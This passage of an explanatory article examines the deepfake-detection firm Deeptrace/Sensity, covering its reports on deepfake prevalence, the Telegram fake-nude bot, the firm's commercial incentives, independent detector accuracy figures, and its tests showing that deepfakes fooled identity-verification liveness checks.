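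The company's own later figures do not settle the matter. By the time Patrini spoke in an interview with I amsterdam, apparently in 2020, the company's count had passed 44,000 videos, and over 95% were still sexual. But the company would probably have found a similar share if it had kept searching similar places.

### Gabon and Malaysia

Much of the press coverage of deepfakes in 2019 was about elections, and Patrini's foreword highlighted two political cases on which Deeptrace had offered technical advice. Rappler's *Porn, politics are key targets in 'deepfakes'* quoted his description of them as "possibly the most powerful indications" that deepfakes were already destabilising politics. Evidence that has come out since makes it doubtful that either case involved a deepfake.

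The first was in Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had disappeared from public view for months. On 9 December 2018 the vice-president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019). The government then released a video of Bongo giving the usual New Year's address. He looked strange in it, and some critics, including the politician Bruno Moubamba, called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, which failed. They cited his odd appearance in the video as proof that something was wrong.

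Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to poor health, make-up and cosmetic surgery. Bongo later appeared in public and was still president in 2023, when officers took power after a disputed election, according to PRNigeria's *Was Gabon’s Senate President Caught Escaping With Bags of Money* (2023).

Some later accounts, such as Gizmodo's *‘Deepfake’ Claims Helped Lead to a Coup in Gabon*, still give deepfakes a role by blaming the rumour instead of the video. The rumour may have added to the unrest, but the soldiers could make their argument without it, because a genuine video of a president looking unwell after a stroke would also be evidence that something was wrong. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* more cautiously calls the video itself one of the triggers.

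The Malaysian case began in June 2019 with a sex video that allegedly showed the economic affairs minister, Azmin Ali, with a male aide to another minister. Sex between men is a crime in Malaysia. The aide said the video was real, and the police arrested him. Azmin denied being the man in it, and his supporters, including the prime minister, argued that it was a deepfake. Ajder and colleagues reported that international experts had found no sign of manipulation, and that it was still unclear whether Azmin would face charges.

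No charges followed. Police said the leader of a political party had paid hundreds of thousands of ringgit to have the video made and distributed, the journalist Amy Chew reported. In January 2020 the attorney general, Tommy Thomas, announced that Malaysia's cybersecurity agency had found the footage authentic but its resolution too low for facial recognition, according to The Edge Markets. An American company could not identify anyone either, the South China Morning Post reported in *No charges over Azmin Ali sex video, Malaysia’s attorney general says*. Azmin called the decision a vindication and the video a plot, according to The Fiji Times' *Malaysia’s attorney-general drops sex-video case; minister denounces plot*.

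The two cases do support a narrower claim that Ajder and colleagues made in their conclusions, that awareness of deepfakes is enough to undermine trust in video even when no deepfake exists. The 2018 essay had warned of this. The problem is real, but the foreword conflated it with forged videos bringing down governments.

The rest of the study was more cautious in its claims about politics and crime. One of its main examples of political deception required no machine learning. Someone slowed down a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she sounded drunk, and the result had 2.2 million views on one Facebook page within 48 hours. Ajder and colleagues also noted that the claim that a synthetic voice was used to defraud the German energy firm's UK subsidiary came from the firm's insurer, and that nobody had released a recording or other proof.

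### One photograph is enough

By October 2020 the company had changed its name to Sensity. That month, *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020) described an automated service on the messaging app Telegram that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The service had been running since July 2019.

The face-swapping programs behind most of the videos in the 2019 count had to be trained separately on each face, which took many pictures of the same person. One commercial service described in the 2019 study required 250 photographs and two days of processing. Celebrities were the obvious targets, partly because so many pictures of them are online. The service on Telegram used a generative adversarial network that had already been trained on images of other women to generate a naked body that fit a clothed photograph. It could process a picture of someone new without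 further training. The processing ran on the operators' servers, so users needed neither skill nor a powerful computer.

The number of pictures needed fell from hundreds to one. Patrini told BuzzFeed News that the service affected so many private individuals because "only one profile picture from Facebook is enough". The Miami Herald's *Fake nude photos of thousands of real women are circulating online* repeated his remarks.

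A poll of the service's users suggests the same shift, with 63% saying they were mainly interested in women they knew in real life. Sensity put the share interested in private individuals of any kind at 70%, against 16% for celebrities. These percentages are rough because the operators ran the poll themselves and users chose whether to answer. Sensity also looked at the pictures users had posted. Most seemed to come from social media or private conversations, and most of the women did not appear to be public figures. Some pictures appeared to show minors. "Usually it's young girls," Patrini said in MIT Technology Review's *A deepfake bot is being used to “undress” underage girls* (2020).

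The difference from the 2019 figure of 99% entertainers is due partly to the change in technology and partly to where the researchers looked. The 2019 study counted videos on public websites and could identify only well-known people, while the 2020 study examined still images in a community where users targeted people they knew. The results therefore do not show that celebrities had stopped being targets or that private individuals had been safe a year earlier.

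### Counting the women

By the end of July 2020, users had posted 104,852 fake nude images in two public channels. Sensity used this count as an estimate of the number of women pictured, and most newspapers repeated that estimate. The number of women in those channels was lower if users posted several pictures of the same woman, but the count also left out images that users kept or shared privately. Ajder and colleagues thought the true number of women was probably much higher, and this seems reasonable. Still, the service rewarded users whose pictures attracted likes, which gave them a reason to post, so the share of images kept private may be smaller than it would be elsewhere.

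The report also stated that the number of images had grown by 198% in three months. It gave monthly figures for only one of the channels, which went from 14,942 images in April to 24,168 in July, a rise of 62%. For both statements to be true, the number of images on the other channel must have roughly quadrupled, which is possible but can't be checked from the report's figures.

The summary of the report gives about 101,080 members and the main text gives 103,585. Both figures add up the members of seven channels, and many people probably belonged to more than one. The largest channel had 45,615 members, so the real number lies between that and the combined total. In another poll, 70% of the more than 7,200 users who responded said they lived in Russia or another former Soviet country. The women came from a wider range of countries, including Argentina, Italy and the United States.

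What users did with the images is less clear. Ajder and colleagues explained how someone could use them for public shaming or extortion, but said they could not tell how often this happened outside Telegram. The team identified and wrote to a handful of the women, but none replied. Patrini did have first-hand accounts from influencers and YouTubers, who described how people had sent fake pornographic images of them to their sponsors, causing them distress and financial trouble.

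### Responses, and the problem since 2020

Sensity said it had passed its findings to Telegram, to law enforcement agencies including the FBI, and to the Russian social network VK, where it had found more than 380 pages devoted to explicit deepfakes. Telegram did not respond to Sensity or MIT Technology Review. VK told MIT Technology Review that it blocks such communities and would run a further check. However, it told the Miami Herald's publisher that it had received no report or warning from Sensity. Patrini said that contacting the authorities had not had "any tangible effect on these communities". An update to the online summary of Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* said that the Italian data protection authority had opened an investigation into Telegram.

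The use of Telegram services to create deepfake nudes grew after 2020. That year Sensity described one service whose channels had about 100,000 members. In October 2024 Wired found about 50 such services with up to 4 million monthly users in total, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Wired counted monthly users of many services and Sensity counted members of the channels around one. Wired's total may also count some people more than once, since some probably use several services. But even a quarter of that total would be about ten times the 2020 figure.

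Wired's investigation, which was independent of Sensity, supports Patrini's remark in 2020 that the findings were "only the tip of the iceberg". It also supports a more specific forecast he made that year. At the time, people could apply the technique to video only one frame at a time, with crude results, and Patrini told MIT Technology Review that others would perfect this and sell it as a service. By 2024 the press was reporting services that produced fake sexual videos as well as photographs. However, Wired counted users rather than videos, so its data cannot be used to check the 96% figure from 2019 or to estimate what share of existing deepfake videos Deeptrace's search found.

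Governments have started to act against the tools as well as the people who share the images. Biometric Update reported that the British government pledged in December 2025 to ban apps that make fake nudes. Sensity had contacted Telegram and the police more than five years earlier.

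## Sensity as a business: detection, its limits and a change of leadership

### A new name and two products

Deeptrace became Sensity during 2020. The exact date is unconfirmed, but the company published its October report about Telegram under the new name, and Kaptur introduced it as "ex-Deeptrace labs" in an interview with Patrini that year. Patrini gave no reason for the change in the interview, but the company probably chose a broader name because it wanted to cover "other forms of malicious visual media" as well as deepfakes.

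The company also began to call itself the world's first "visual threat intelligence" company, a description that appears in its World Economic Forum profile. In computer security, threat intelligence means systematically monitoring who makes, sells and spreads harmful material, and providing this to clients as a paid service. Security firms mostly did this for malicious software and stolen data, and Sensity proposed to do it for images and video.

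Patrini described two products to Kaptur. One was a detection service for customers who already had a suspicious file. They sent Sensity the file or a link to it and got back a report, with confidence scores, of automatic tests for traces of known synthesis tools. The other was a subscription for customers who did not know where a fake of them might appear. Sensity monitored hundreds of sources, including underground forums and the dark web, and alerted the client when it found something.

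Software did only part of the monitoring. Tech Brew's *Pornographic “Deepfake Ecosystem” on Telegram Uncovered by Sensity* reported that human analysts also searched underground communities, and that Sensity had found the Telegram channels by searching for keywords. Keyword searches work only for public channels, so if someone shared a fake in a private chat, the person depicted would get no alert.

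Sensity also helped get content removed, through partners in legal technology. Patrini said a complaint about harassment or misuse of a person's image was often enough, and that copyright was sometimes another option. If a site refused to cooperate, Sensity could still try to get search engines to stop listing it.

Patrini said the most concerned potential customers were entertainment companies whose clients were already targets, brands worried about their reputation, and organisations preparing for disinformation. Most of the women in the Telegram report were private individuals, who were unlikely to pay for a monitoring subscription. The company's research therefore drew attention to victims its business was not mainly built to serve.

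Product Hunt's *Sensity* (2021) dates the public launch of the detection platform to 19 February 2021. By then the company was also advertising it as a way to check whether a new LinkedIn contact was a real person.

### Money and motives

Sensity has raised little money for a technology company of its age. In January 2026 it announced a $2.1 million round led by Auriga Cyber Ventures and joined by Betaworks Ventures, which brought its total to $3.2 million, according to Simplify's *Sensity*, a jobs-site page that collects the company's announcements. These figures imply that it had raised about $1.1 million earlier, although an undated Wellfound listing gives $1.4 million. The company said that it had tripled its revenue in a year and become profitable, and that it hoped to pass $4 million in annual recurring revenue in 2026.

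A larger sum came from the European Innovation Council, which funds young technology companies for the EU. In mid-2026, it chose Sensity as one of 38 companies from 1,760 proposals. Biometric Update's *Sensity AI gets EIC funding for forensics-focused deepfake detection models* puts Sensity's share at €4.9 million, including a €2.5 million grant. *Top 5 deepfake detection tools 2026* cites an EU database entry that lists the grant as €2,479,190, for a project starting on 1 October 2026. The rest is presumably an equity investment. ERA Portal Austria's *EIC selects 38 start-ups and SMEs for funding* (2026) says these investments follow the grants and depend on each company's development, so Sensity may not have received that part yet.

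Sensity sells protection against deepfakes and also publishes figures on the threat they pose, so it benefits when that threat looks large. Its 2019 and 2020 reports still described their methods in enough detail for readers to find the weak points, but some later claims are much harder to check. In the July 2026 announcement of the EU funding, Patrini said that 75% of all businesses had experienced deepfake fraud in 2025, and the announcement gave no source. Taken literally, this is very hard to believe, because most businesses are tiny, though the figure may come from a survey of larger companies. A report on threats in 2023 and early 2024 used anonymised data from Sensity's own clients, according to Nordot. Companies that pay for deepfake detection are likely to face more deepfakes than most.

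Patrini's opinions about the market deserve the same caution. In 2020, Patrini told Tech Brew that most platforms and messaging companies would not develop their own protection against deepfakes, because "It's not their business, at the end of the day." Patrini sold such protection and so had a commercial interest in this view, but it has some support. *Top 5 deepfake detection tools 2026* reports that Zoom extended its use of Pindrop, a specialist's detector, in March 2026.

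### The case for an imperfect detector

Patrini did not promise that Sensity would catch everything. They told Kaptur that no spam filter or anti-malware program does, and that a deepfake detector is especially likely to miss fakes made with a tool nobody has seen before. Patrini told I amsterdam that people had noticed that faces in deepfakes did not blink, because the pictures used to make them mostly showed open eyes. The problem briefly seemed solved, but within days there were deepfakes that blinked. Patrini did not think the problem would "ever be solved completely".

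The argument for buying a detector anyway was that "only a handful of tools", with their variants, produced the vast majority of deepfakes online. A detector trained on those tools would do well overall even if it did badly on new ones. If s is the share of deepfakes that come from familiar tools, then

overall recall = s × recall on familiar tools + (1 − s) × recall on new tools.

Suppose a detector finds 90% of deepfakes made with familiar tools and 50% of those made with other tools. It finds 88% of all deepfakes if familiar tools account for 95% of them, but only 70% if familiar tools account for half.

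The argument is reasonable, but one weakness is that Sensity's evidence for the "handful of tools" came from its own monitoring. The company searched places it already knew, partly with software trained on known fakes, so it would tend to find fakes made with familiar tools. Those tools' true share of fakes could be lower than it appeared.

The argument's other weakness is that it concerns averages. It suits a platform that screens millions of uploads, where most forgers use popular tools and a single missed video matters little. But a fraudster seeking a large payment can choose a tool because detectors miss its output. The detector in the example has a recall of 50% against that person, however rare the tool is. The comparison with spam filters also fails here, because one missed spam message does almost no harm.

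In a July 2026 announcement, Sensity described the problem in harsher terms, calling it a "critical limitation" of all detection platforms on the market that their classifiers lose accuracy on fakes from generators absent from their training data. A classifier that only has to separate real from fake can succeed in training by learning the quirks of particular generators. When a new generator without those quirks becomes popular, its developer has to retrain the classifier by hand, at considerable cost. Sensity said it had avoided this by training its models to recognise general forensic patterns separately from identifying particular generators. This might well help, but the announcement included no test on unseen generators to show how much.

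### How well detectors work in 2025 and 2026

In independent tests, detectors do much worse on realistic material than on standard research datasets. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) found that all the leading detectors it tested had significant limitations under more varied conditions, despite near-perfect results on existing datasets. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested academic and commercial detectors on political deepfakes that had circulated since 2018, and stressed the limitations of the commercial ones.

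Ceartas' *Measuring Deepfake Detection Accuracy* gives figures for the best commercial detector of each kind. Ceartas has a commercial interest too, but its data came from outside the company. According to its *Deepfake Detection Benchmark (Quarterly)*, the data consisted of recordings and images in 52 languages, collected in 2024 from social media and through TrueMedia.org.

| Material | Accuracy, best commercial detector | Recall, best commercial detector | Accuracy, average open-source detector |
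|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 71% | 60% |
| Audio | 89% | 84% | 42% |
| Images | 82% | 71% | 63% |

The best commercial detector missed 29% of the fake videos. Another product, Compass Vision, did somewhat better on images, with 87% accuracy and 83% recall.

Trained people can still outperform software at detecting fake images. Adaptive Security's *How to Evaluate Deepfake Detection Tools* (2026) summarises an evaluation by Rettinger and colleagues in which a professional investigator classified 94% of 250 images correctly, compared with 79% for the best automated classifier. On images less than 500 pixels wide, accuracy fell to 44–52%. In Patrini's weekend experiment in 2018, by contrast, the networks far outscored the volunteers on small images, but those networks had trained on fakes from the same program that made the test images.

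Sensity AI's *Forensic Deepfake Detection* advertises a much higher figure, 98% accuracy "on public datasets", but high scores on such datasets have failed to carry over to real use. No independent score for Sensity's detector seems to exist for 2025 or 2026. Fraunhofer AISEC's *VendorBench-100* lists five commercial services, but not Sensity. Resemble AI's *Top 10 deepfake detection tools for enterprise security in 2026* marks Sensity's accuracy as "Self-reported only". Resemble is a competitor that ranks itself first, and it leaves out Sensity's audio detection, listing only images and video, but it seems to be right about the lack of outside testing.

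The missing test matters more now because Sensity's customers have changed. In 2020 it mainly courted brands and entertainment companies. Its current website is aimed at police, forensic laboratories, courts and governments, and describes installations that automatically screen every media file taken in as evidence. Even if the detector really is right 98% of the time on both real and fake files, most of its alarms would be false where fakes are rare, as with Patrini's 2018 detector. If one seized file in 1,000 were fake, only about one flagged file in 21 would be. A flag would still help decide which files an expert should look at first, but it would be a poor basis for telling a court that a particular recording is fake. Sensity promises "court-ready" reports on its website, whereas Patrini cautioned in his 2018 essay that a detector gives a probability and not proof.

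Forensic researchers have become less confident in people's ability to spot deepfakes unaided. Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, argued that voice cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". According to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, has found that most people can no longer tell real photographs, videos or voices from AI-made ones. Farid, who said "I feel like I'm going blind," has also begun to fail tests he designed himself.

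Farid still trusts a full forensic investigation to give the right answer, but it takes time, and he thinks a fake on social media has most of its effect within 20 minutes. This is a good argument for automated detectors, which give results in seconds. But it also means that people will often act on a result before anyone has checked it.

### Identity checks

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges have to establish who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer", or KYC. Many do it online. The customer photographs an identity document and their own face, and software compares the two. A liveness test then checks that a real person is in front of the camera. An active test requires the person to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive one only analyses the image.

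Sensity moved into this market itself, offering to detect fake identities and forged documents. In May 2022 it published a report on how well the existing products resisted deepfakes. It had attacked ten widely used vendors, which it did not name, with software of its own. Biometric Update's *Sensity alleges biometric onboarding providers downplaying deepfake threat* gives the results:

| Type of check | Systems tested | Systems fooled |
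|---|---|---|
| Active liveness | 5 | 5 |
| Passive liveness | 5 | 4 |
| Identity document verification | 5 | 5 |
| Complete KYC process | 4 | 4 |

Active tests, which ask the person to make a movement, fail because a real-time deepfake copies the attacker's own movements. This result is the most surprising, because such a test seems like a good way to expose a fake.

Patrini told Biometric Update that Sensity had warned the vendors several months before publication, and that they had played down or dismissed the results. He said they usually answered that their clients would not be interested in a fix. Thalen's *Deepfakes can fool biometric checks used by banks, research finds* quotes a blunter account from Francesco Cavalli: "they said 'we do not care'". Both accounts come from Sensity, which was selling a remedy for its competitors' weaknesses. Because the vendors are anonymous, nobody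 else can ask them for their version.

The central finding is still credible because academic researchers reached similar conclusions. Penn State reported that most of the face-liveness services its team examined did not always detect altered photos or videos. Weiss (2022) mentions a South Korean team that found many facial recognition services could not spot high-quality fakes. Weiss also notes that Sensity's results do not extend to systems with depth sensors.

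The table shows how many systems Sensity could fool, which is little evidence of how often criminals tried or succeeded. Patrini reported fast growth in such attacks, particularly among clients in Latin America, but gave no numbers. According to a summary of Sensity AI's *Deepfakes vs Biometric KYC Verification* (2022), the report's main real case was a $76.2 million tax fraud in China. Biometric Update wrote only that the fraudsters appeared to have used deepfakes, and considered it an open question how easily others could carry out such attacks on a large scale.

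### Live video calls

In 2020, Patrini told Kaptur that Sensity could not yet offer detection of live face-swapping. Sensity had recently found several tools that let someone join a Zoom, Skype or Teams call with another person's face. Patrini thought this was especially dangerous during the pandemic, when companies were discussing confidential matters and payments by video.

The best-known case since then is the fraud against Arup, a British engineering company. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25.5 million after a video meeting with people who looked like the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The case supports Patrini's warning about fake colleagues in video meetings, but it is weaker evidence for the live face-swapping he described, because Hong Kong police believed at the time that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance.

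The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) treats the Arup fraud as part of a much larger trend, with losses from deepfake fraud above $200 million in the first quarter of 2025. Ben Colman, who wrote the article, runs the detection company Reality Defender, so he has the same commercial interest as Patrini. In October 2026, *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reported that fraudsters had used AI impersonation to take €95 million (about $108 million) from the Italian bank Fideuram, more than four times the Arup loss. The fraudsters used messaging, so a convincing face on a call may not be necessary.

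Detecting a fake during a call is harder than checking a file, because the program has to answer within seconds, often on an ordinary computer. Sensity told Kaptur in 2020 that it would soon explore this. Six years later, its real-time analysis on limited hardware still needed improvement, and part of the EU grant is for that work.

### Who leads Sensity

There is no good evidence that Patrini has stopped leading Sensity. The suggestion comes from The Org's career profile *Giorgio Patrini*, which describes the Sensity post as a previous one and lists Patrini as co-founder of Mystral.ai (not the French company Mistral AI) since March 2023. But the profile's heading still gives Patrini's position as co-founder, chief executive and chief scientist of Sensity.

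The company's announcement of 15 July 2026 is much stronger evidence. It quotes Patrini as "CEO and co-founder of Sensity AI", more than three years after the supposed move. Patrini may have worked on both companies at once, or left Sensity for a time and come back, but no known company statement supports either. Wellfound lists Cavalli as co-founder and chief operating officer, so Cavalli is probably the unnamed co-founder Patrini mentioned to Kaptur.
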